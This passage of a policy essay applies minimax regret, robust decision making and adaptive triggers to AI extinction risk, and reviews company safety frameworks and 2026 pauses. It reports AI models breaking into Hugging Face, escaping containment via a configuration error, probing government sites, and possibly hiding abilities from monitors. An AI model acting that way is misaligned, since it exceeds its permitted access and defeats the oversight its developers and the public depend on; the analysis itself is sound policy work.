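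Anchoring can therefore affect the decision by shifting the range. Officials who ask "Could it be as high as 10%?" will probably get a higher upper limit than officials who ask "Could it be as high as 1%?" The 3% in this example matches the AI experts' final median in the Persuasion Tournament, which was half their initial median. Another halving, to 1.5%, would have changed the minimax-regret choice from Halt to Safeguards.

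Including everybody's estimate doesn't solve the problem. If the range ran from Jensen Huang's zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, its top would depend on one person. A range from 0% to 100% is worse, because no ordinary evidence can narrow it. Evidence that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten changes a range of 0.01%–3% to about 0.1%–24%. But it can't change a probability of 0% or 100%, so the full range stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia.

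Using a range also raises the question of why its ends should be exact when the estimate itself couldn't be. One could give each end its own range, then do the same for the ends of those ranges, and so on without limit. The encyclopedia's practical answer is to go no further than the problem requires. For minimax regret, officials only need to decide whether the top of the range is above about 1.9%, not whether it is 3% or 4%. They could ask forecasters that question privately, in both percentages and odds, and treat the choice as unsettled if forecasters answered differently in the two formats.

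### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person has one exact probability for each event and updates it as evidence arrives. Their strong argument against decision rules that use a range of probabilities is that people who follow these rules can turn down free information or miss a guaranteed gain.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that someone who maximises expected value should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how the worst-case rule can break this principle. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin.

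Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%, so a bet that pays $100 on heads is worth $50. If you then see the claim facing up, the coin landed heads only if the claim is true, and you have no idea whether it is. The chance of heads could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as it could if you saw the denial, so the bet is worth nothing under the worst-case rule. If you could swap the bet for $40, you would refuse before looking but accept afterwards, whatever you saw. Knowing this, you should be willing to pay up to $10 not to look.

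A government could face the same problem with a safety test. Suppose it is sure that the risk is 0.9%, so Safeguards has an expected loss of 65 and Halt has 68. A test then shows whether an AI model behaves badly, and the two results are equally likely. Bad behaviour could mean that the model is dangerous, but good behaviour could mean that a dangerous model is hiding its intentions. One result would put the risk at 1.8% and the other at zero, but nobody knows which is which. After either result, a government following the worst-case rule would assume 1.8% and choose Halt. Before the test, it would therefore expect the free test to raise its expected loss from 65 to 68.

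The obvious remedy is for the government to commit to a plan before the test. If it can't interpret either result, it can decide in advance to keep Safeguards whatever the test shows. This works only if the government can bind itself, and officials who see a worrying result may abandon the plan. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part, but not all, of Good's principle holds for people who use ranges of probabilities.

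The argument about guaranteed gains comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a coin could have any chance of landing heads. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case will refuse both, although taking both would guarantee a profit of $5. The unanimity rule can even allow a sure loss. It permits someone who already holds both bets to give up A, because its value could be negative, and then give up B for the same reason, ending with nothing instead of a certain $5.

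Elga concluded that rational people must have exact probabilities. Chandler replied that at least one way of using ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga hadn't justified the stronger one. Elga has since acknowledged, in a correction to his paper, that some rules forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele add that a rule that allows someone to refuse both, without requiring it, may still be reasonable.

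People who follow the worst-case rule avoid Elga's trap if they judge the two bets together, because the package pays at least $5. Governments can likewise review related policies together. A ministry that judges an AI inspection scheme alone may reject it because the danger might be small, while another may reject support for AI medicine because the danger might be large. Together, the two policies might do reasonably well whether the danger is small or large.

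Bayesians can avoid these problems without special planning, but they do so by requiring an exact probability even when the evidence doesn't support one.

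## Testing policies against many possible futures

The decision rules in the last section pick from a fixed list of policies. A government can also ask under what conditions each policy would fail, and then try to design a better one. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for doing this with a computer, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND around 2000.

This approach grew out of an argument about war games. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British fleet needed weeks to reach them, and everyone knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the champions of its combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The champions declined, saying that the models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered how useful such insight was. Bankes argued in 1993 that a model nobody can validate is still useful for working out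 what follows from many different assumptions, as long as nobody treats a single run as a forecast.

### How the procedure works

Analysts and decision-makers start by listing the available policies, the uncertainties that could affect the results, the relationships that connect policies to outcomes (usually a computer model), and the measures of success. The analysts then run every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails, revise the policy to cope with them, and test it again. Finally, they show the decision-makers the trade-offs among the remaining policies.

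Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast robust decision making (RDM) with planning around one best-estimate future. RDM also goes further than sensitivity analysis, which Cai describes as the most common method for deep uncertainty. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes a model, a scenario or an input and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Changing one input at a time can miss failures that occur only when two or three things go wrong together.

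A cost-benefit analysis starts with a forecast of the risk. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts consider probabilities last, when they ask how likely a policy's failure conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice. People who disagree about the risk from AI can therefore do most of the analysis together.

### Ninety futures for the three invented policies

A small version of the procedure is possible by hand with Proceed, Safeguards and Halt. Suppose the costs and the loss from catastrophe stay as before, but three other things are uncertain:

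- the risk if the government proceeds, which could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% or 3%
- the share of the risk that Safeguards removes, which could be 10%, 30% or 50%
- the share that Halt removes, which could be 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, nothing or −20% (a backfire)

These values combine into 90 futures. Here, a policy fails in a future if its expected loss is more than 40 units above that of the best policy for that future. Proceed fails in 21 futures and Safeguards in 6. Halt fails in 66, including all 36 in which the risk is 0.1% or less.

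The next step is scenario discovery, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines as identifying the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. Analysts often do this with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). We can picture the 90 futures as points in a room, with a different uncertainty along its length, width and height, and the failures in red. PRIM starts with a box that fills the room and repeatedly cuts off the thin slice whose removal most raises the share of red points in the box. The analyst stops when most points in the box are red, or when further cuts would leave too many red points outside.

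The table shows boxes of this kind for Safeguards, each adding a condition to the one above.

| Condition added | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Share of the box that fails | Share of all failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 6 | 7% | 100% |
| The risk is 3% | 18 | 6 | 33% | 100% |
| Halt would remove at least 40% of it | 9 | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Safeguards removes at most 30% | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
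| Safeguards removes only 10% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |

The fourth row is a reasonable place to stop. In words, Safeguards fails when the danger is high, a halt would work and the safeguards are weak.

That description suggests a way to revise Safeguards. Suppose a stricter version costs 15 units instead of 2 and removes 30 percentage points more of the risk in every future. Strict Safeguards fails in only one of the 90 futures. Adding it to the list also raises the original version's failures from 6 to 18, because the stricter version does better whenever the risk is 3%.

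The officials can then weigh giving up 13 more units in every future against removing another 30% of the risk. Strict Safeguards is better than the original Safeguards when the risk is above 0.43%. If nobody had thought of Strict Safeguards, the officials would have had to ask how likely the fourth row's conditions are. Halt beats the original Safeguards by 72 units on average when those conditions all hold and loses to it by about 57 otherwise, so Halt is the better choice only if the chance that they all hold is above 44%. An official who gives the 3% risk less than a 44% chance can reject Halt without estimating the other conditions, because they can only lower the chance that all of them hold.

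### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In an early application published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Their model simulated many businesses choosing among energy technologies and learning about new ones from their own experience and from one another. It had thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology and the damage from warming.

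There were far too many possible combinations to run, so Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative futures, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe. These futures all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and compared the policies by regret.

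Combining a tax with a subsidy could do better than a tax alone if businesses had different preferences and either the technologies improved greatly as more people adopted them or businesses could learn about them by using them. Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after finding this. They mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of the economy violating classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Readers could use the map to find the better policy given their own beliefs. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high.

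RAND has since used the method for coastal protection and energy. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies it to long-term water supply, where past rainfall is becoming a poor guide to the future.

### How fast to cut emissions

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used a stress test to study how quickly the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. They built 100 models, one for each combination of two climate models, two estimates of what the cuts would cost, five estimates of the damage from warming, and five published scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions.

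For each model, they found the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were true, which produced 100 candidate policies. They then tested every candidate in every model and ranked the candidates by their largest regret. The policy whose largest regret is smallest cuts net emissions to zero by 2050, whereas about 80% of the candidates take longer and 30% take until after 2100. Under that policy, expected warming peaks at 2.2°C on average and at 2.6°C in the worst model. Across all the candidates, peak expected warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

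Fast cuts ranked best because emitting too much did more harm than emitting too little. Exceeding the best policy's emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon caused about four times as much regret, on average, as falling short of them by the same amount. The worst cases came from a damage estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Only 20 of the 100 models use that estimate, but they account for most of the largest regrets, which the ranking depends on.

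Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster pace to avoiding regret instead of maximising average welfare. The policy they calculated to give the highest average welfare, with all 100 models weighted equally, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. But their other results cast doubt on this explanation. When they ranked the candidates by average regret instead of largest regret, the winner again reached zero in 2050. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on which policy the government picks. The two calculations therefore had the same goal but gave dates almost thirty years apart, most likely because the regret ranking was limited to the 100 candidates while the equal-weights calculation allowed any path. If so, the list of candidates affected the pace at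 least as much as the switch to avoiding regret.

The team acknowledges that it had few models of what emission cuts would cost. The two it used are versions of the same older model and differ mainly in when technology could start removing more carbon than the world emits. Because the test includes five estimates of damage but hardly any variety in costs, it is better at finding the failures of slow policies than those of fast ones. The policies also never change as people learn more about the climate.

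### A stress test for AI policy

The British Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) lists AI with climate change and demographic change as subjects where officials should consider how different futures might emerge instead of forecasting one. For AI extinction policy, the list of uncertainties would probably include at least these:

| Uncertainty | Favourable end | Unfavourable end | Policy most at risk |
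|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Regulators have ten years to prepare | AI outgrows new rules within a year | Detailed safety standards |
| Warning before harm | Small failures come years earlier | The first serious failure is the catastrophe | Waiting for evidence |
| Compliance abroad | Every country with advanced chips takes part | A rival continues in secret | A halt |
| Effect of the policy on risk | It removes most of the danger | It moves the work to less careful developers | Any active policy |

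The measures of success could include the chance of catastrophe, the financial cost, delays to medicines, how many people control the most powerful systems, and whether a later government could reverse the policy. The invented example measures everything in a single unit of loss. In RDM, analysts can report each measure separately, so an official who cares most about cures and one who cares most about extinction can use the same results.

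No published study appears to have tested policies on AI extinction risk using the whole procedure. In 2024, Pilditch recommended drawing on methods for deep uncertainty in AI safety policy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even well-established risk management methods have been used comparatively little for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They also find that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus.

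*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct case for RDM. Leading AI companies have policies specifying which test results should make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha considers these policies strong on decisions inside one company but weak on emergencies that involve several organisations. For instance, they have no explicit response to a model that escapes from a company's servers but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

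Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of such scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to each one. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. Like RDM, this searches for failures, but it uses written plans instead of a simulation and could start before anyone has a good model. The registry is still a proposal, and Mengesha expects resistance because companies benefit from keeping their options open.

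Like AI policy, climate policy often lacks such tests. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) notes that climate policy modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the results to design robust policies.

### Hidden probabilities

Critics say that choosing which futures to test reintroduces probabilities, much as spreading out the voters did in the last section. The five risk levels in the invented example are bunched near the bottom of the range. Spacing them evenly from 0.01% to 3% would raise the number of futures in which Safeguards fails from 6 to 10 and lower the number in which Halt fails from 66 to 57, even though the danger would be the same. Including Hinton's 10%, which the list omits, would add 18 futures, and Safeguards would fail in half of them.

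Mogensen and Thorstad's reply about the voters applies here too, but people who use RDM have a more practical answer, which is that the method's main product is a description of when a policy fails. With the original three policies, Safeguards fails whenever

risk × (share Halt removes − share Safeguards removes) > 0.88%

and no respacing of the futures alters that. The answer works for the conditions but not for the counts. An analyst who reports that a policy "succeeds in 93% of futures" invites people to read the figure as a probability, and should leave it out or show how it changes with the spacing.

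A government can also openly use partial knowledge about probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses planners, such as those at Britain's National Grid, who build their analysis around a few core scenarios. They may be unable to put a probability on an extreme scenario but still be sure it is less likely than the core scenario it is based on.

Suppose the core scenario is a risk of 0.1% and the extreme one is 1.5%, with Safeguards and Halt still removing 30% and 80% of the risk. Halt is better in the extreme scenario, as shown in the last section. But Safeguards is better on average if the extreme scenario is the less likely of the two. Even if each had a 50% probability, the average loss would be 58 for Safeguards and 66 for Halt. Advisers can therefore choose between the policies without an exact probability if they agree that the extreme scenario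 is less likely, which most of them might accept.

### Models without physics

The objection about models is harder to answer. Climate models are based on well-tested physics, and Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. There is no similar record of AI systems trying to take control, so almost any assumption about such an attempt would pass that kind of test, and the results may reflect only what the programmer believed, however many futures the computer runs.

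Defenders of such a model usually argue, as Bankes does, that it explores assumptions rather than predicts. They can add that the climate studies also depend on matters physics can't settle, such as whether warming slows growth permanently. These are fair reasons to use a weak model, but they don't show that anyone will learn much from it. In the 90-future example, a few lines of algebra give the same failure conditions as the boxes. A simulation is worth building when many parts interact in ways that people can't follow in their heads.

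Researchers could use existing evidence to model some parts of the AI problem, such as how quickly smugglers get around export controls on chips, how long regulators take to respond to an accident, or how often inspectors detect a hidden data centre. These models would show whether a halt is likely to hold, but not whether an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone. The analysis could still include that risk as a range of values clearly labelled as assumptions.

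### Surprises outside the set

A stress test covers only the futures that somebody thought to include. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* says that experts and decision-makers "are sure to be surprised", and recommends using several models and continuing to learn. A document hosted by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, advises planners to vary the set of scenarios as well as the probabilities and costs, partly because some events may be entirely unforeseen.

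RDM reduces the problem to some extent. The computer can produce combinations that a committee would never have written down, and people who see a policy fail often think of new dangers and new policies. Mogensen and Thorstad also mention a possible argument that a policy which does acceptably in every known scenario is more likely to avoid disaster in an unknown one, but they aren't sure they endorse it. The argument is most plausible when the unknown scenario resembles the tested ones, because a policy's success across every combination of three numbers is little evidence of how it would handle a danger that none of those numbers describes.

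Engineers deal with dangers they can't foresee partly by building in extra strength and preparing for emergencies in general. Gutfraind (2023) argues in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* that robust design and contingency planning can help even against "unknown unknowns", because they don't require precise forecasts. For AI, a tested procedure for shutting down large data centres quickly could help in many emergencies that nobody has listed, provided the people in charge noticed the emergency in time and the AI couldn't stop them.

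## Policies that change as evidence arrives

The policies stress-tested in the last section stayed the same regardless of what anyone learned. A government can instead start with a moderate policy, watch for evidence about the danger, and tighten or loosen the policy in response. This approach relies less on today's estimate of extinction risk, but it works only if the evidence arrives early enough and somebody acts on it.

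### Keeping options open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits is too favourable to irreversible steps. Suppose a government could clear a forest to build a road worth £12 million. The forest is equally likely to be worth £4 million or £18 million, which averages £11 million, so clearing it now seems to gain £1 million. But if a survey will reveal the forest's value within a year, the government can wait and clear it only if the value is low. That gives a 50% chance of gaining £8 million, or £4 million on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than £3 million. Economists call the extra value of staying free to use new information option value.

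Nobody can undo extinction, and some steps that might lead to it are also permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. Option value is a reason to hold off on such steps.

A halt can be hard to undo as well. A country that stops may never regain its lead, emergency powers may outlast the emergency, and resuming work can't help people who have already died waiting for a cure. Climate economists faced the same problem in the 1990s. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the cuts prove unnecessary.

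The forest example also assumes that the survey will go ahead while the government waits. With AI, some of the evidence may come only from building and studying more capable systems, a possibility Bostrom's timing model includes, so a long halt could delay the information that would justify ending the halt. A two-week pause in training keeps nearly every option open, while a permanent ban and a public release of weights each eliminate some.

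### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this idea into a planning method in 2013, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners first set objectives and list possible actions, then estimate the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the objectives. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres.

The planners then draw a diagram like an underground map, in which each line is an action and each station is a point where they could switch to another. They use it to choose a near-term action that leaves good routes open. They also choose signposts, the measurements to watch, and triggers, the values at which they will change course. Finally, they prepare the next action, carry out the near-term one, keep measuring, and redraw the map as they learn.

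A trigger has to leave enough time for the next action. If the current dyke can cope with a 50-centimetre rise in sea level, the sea could rise by a centimetre a year, and a higher dyke takes 20 years to plan and build, the planners must start when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres.

For the three invented policies, the near-term action could be Safeguards. The signposts could be containment failures and tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. The trigger could be a model evading shutdown in an outside test, and the prepared next move would be Halt, with the law drafted and inspectors trained in advance. The plan also needs a trigger for relaxing the rules, such as five years of tests that find nothing, because otherwise it can only become stricter.

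Governments often fail to prepare. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. They recommend being ready to adapt whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future capabilities.

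### How good the warning has to be

The earlier example with two possible worlds shows how much depends on the warning. The risk is 10% in the high-risk world and 0.1% in the low-risk one. Suppose a fourth policy, Adapt, keeps the safeguards, watches for danger and prepares a halt. It costs 5 units, including the 2 for the safeguards. In the high-risk world, a warning arrives in time with probability *q*, and if it does, the government orders the halt.

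In the low-risk world, Adapt's expected loss is 5 + 7 = 12. In the high-risk world, it is 5 + 700 = 705 without a warning. With a warning, the government's halt adds 50 but lowers the remaining loss to 200, so the total is 5 + 50 + 200 = 255. Averaged over both cases, the expected loss in the high-risk world is therefore 705 − 450*q*.

If the high-risk world has a weight of 30%, Adapt's overall expected loss is 219.9 − 135*q*. Halting now has an expected loss of 111.4, so Adapt is better only if *q* is above about 80%. If the weight is 5%, Adapt's expected loss is 46.65 − 22.5*q*, which is better than Safeguards, the best fixed policy, only if *q* is above about 13%. The table gives the thresholds for other weights.

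| Weight on the high-risk world | Best fixed policy | Adapt is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Safeguards | 67% |
| 5% | Safeguards | 13% |
| 10% | Halt | 21% |
| 30% | Halt | 80% |
| 50% | Halt | 92% |
| 90% | Halt | Never |

Someone who wants to wait for more evidence is therefore making a claim about *q* as well as about the risk. Two officials who both give the high-risk world a 30% weight should disagree about halting if one expects a warning with 90% confidence and the other with 50%. A government that refuses to choose a weight still needs to estimate *q*, because under minimax regret Adapt beats Halt only if *q* is above about 92%.

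For a warning to work, a sign of danger has to appear, somebody has to recognise it, and somebody with the authority to stop has to do so. If each of these has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three, *q*, is only 73%. An AI system that hides its abilities would lower *q* further.

Late warnings are worth much less. Suppose a warning is certain to come in the high-risk world, but only after half the danger has passed. Adapt's expected loss in that world is then 505, and at a weight of 30% the government should halt now.

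False alarms make Adapt less attractive, because halting in the low-risk world wastes 45 units. With a weight of 5% and *q* at 50%, Adapt is better than Safeguards only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 19%. But if officials could end a mistaken halt after it had wasted 5 units, Adapt would be better even if a false alarm were certain. Sensitive triggers therefore make most sense when the action they trigger is brief and reversible.

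### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers under Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

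Xavier proposes agreeing beforehand that certain abilities or kinds of incident will automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would review the whole arrangement every three or six months. This makes the dilemma less severe, because a government can commit to these measures before it has to impose them. But Xavier did not test the proposal, and he notes that there is little evidence of how well existing safeguards work in practice. Several arrangements faced practical tests in 2025 and 2026, though mostly over hacking and weapons rather than extinction.

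### If-then commitments at AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used triggers of this kind. If a model passed a set level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

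Other companies followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies with such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat these policies as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

The companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" abilities needs them during development too. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

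Anthropic's early triggers led it to switch on stronger protections in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But when it announced a revised policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

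In such ambiguous cases Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, which is sensible when they impose a fairly light burden. Ambiguity is a much bigger problem for a trigger meant to get competitors and governments to act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

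### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger. Once a model passed a set level of ability, training could continue only if Anthropic was sure the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

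Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. A RAND report had found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless.

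Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit. In the high-risk world of the invented example, a halt that loses 50 units must remove at least 35% of the risk to be better than Safeguards. A company that halts alone might remove much less, and could increase the risk if its rivals are less careful. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive. It gave up the promise before reaching the higher levels, so there is no way to know whether it would have paused.

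A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, unlike Ulysses, who stayed tied to the mast because his crew ignored his orders to release him. Anthropic published three more versions of its policy between April and May 2026. Some flexibility is necessary when the science changes, but a trigger that the company can move adds little to *q*. Mengesha suggests making companies post bonds that they would lose if they ignored their declared triggers. That would work only if losing the bond cost a company more than it expected to gain by ignoring them.

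### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. In July it gave a few staff access to a model built for long tasks. This limited use served as a second signpost, because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

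In a more serious failure, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

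The breach happened before OpenAI had made its decision about Astra, so the company's written threshold came too late to prevent it. Somebody also has to recognise warning signs as well as record them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI then adopted a more sensitive trigger. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and a false alarm causes only a short interruption. But a model that can hack could do a lot in an hour, and the monitors may miss a model that disguises its intentions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused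 AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, a risk that OpenAI says its training is designed to reduce.

A month later, containment failed again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed.

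Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the incidents happened in the summer, so the public learned of them weeks or months late. OpenAI paused training and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 23 October it said it had resumed with tighter security and no internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

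These pauses are the best evidence so far that a company will stop expensive work when something goes wrong. They were temporary, though, and OpenAI judged for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. They also followed real failures that did limited damage. A policy that takes effect only after such failures would be useless if the first serious failure were the catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under that rule, missing evidence would be enough to stop a run, even without a warning sign. The weakness is that somebody must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

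OpenAI's competitors did not treat its troubles as a trigger to pause. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but outsiders had no agreed test for checking it.

### The US directive of June 2026

The clearest case of a government forcing a stop came on 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter, signed by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access the models. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

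*Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that an alleged method of getting around the models' safeguards led to the ban on foreign use. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the models for everyone. According to Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the *Examiner* was reporting the suspension by 11:18 pm. A government can evidently stop the use of an AI model in an evening, at least when one company controls it.

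The order lasted 18 days. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. LBC reported that Anthropic had objected that rival companies' models could also find minor bugs in code. If so, either the alarm was false or the order should have covered the rivals too.

Security firms were among the customers who lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration, which came just as such models were about to change how companies find and repair software flaws. The suspension was meant to prevent hacking, but it may have weakened some defences against it.

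The directive restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. The officials who issued it were also free to decide differently next time. Condon reports that President Trump, after meeting China's leader in September, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The government had shown that it could stop a model quickly, but companies and other countries had no way to predict what would make it do so again.

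### Measures that help at low and high estimates

Incident reporting, outside testing and the capacity to stop would each raise *q*. They also have uses that don't depend on extinction risk, which helps them pass the test of doing acceptably well at both ends of the range.

| Measure | Use if extinction risk is negligible | Use if it is high | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Victims can repair their systems and other companies can avoid the same fault | Officials see smaller failures before a large one | Staff time, legal exposure, embarrassment |
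| Outside testing | Customers learn about security flaws | A company cannot overlook its own threshold unnoticed | Delay, risk of leaks, ambiguous results |
| Capacity to stop | Companies can limit ordinary hacking and software faults | A halt can begin before the danger grows | Computing power, sudden loss of service |

The incidents on government websites illustrate the first two. OpenAI warned the agencies involved, and the outside evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed the attempted hack, which is a good reason to have people outside the company investigate.

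OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which helps only if someone makes that decision in time. It is also designed to stop output if the system itself breaks down.

These measures take money, staff and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its security changes have caused great expense and delay. It will not pass the monitoring cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Mengesha adds that signposts need constant funding and specialist staff, without which they become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Too many false alarms also create pressure to relax the rules.

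Critics who worry about China object more broadly that anything that slows American companies helps their rivals. Jackson (2026) replies in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete over the benefits left after subtracting the harm from AI accidents. A country that adopts AI later but has fewer serious failures could overtake one that adopted it first. The ability to recover from accidents would mainly protect profits in mild futures, but it might determine whether a state survives in severe ones. His scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits, and they illustrate the argument without measuring how much a given amount of spending improves safety.

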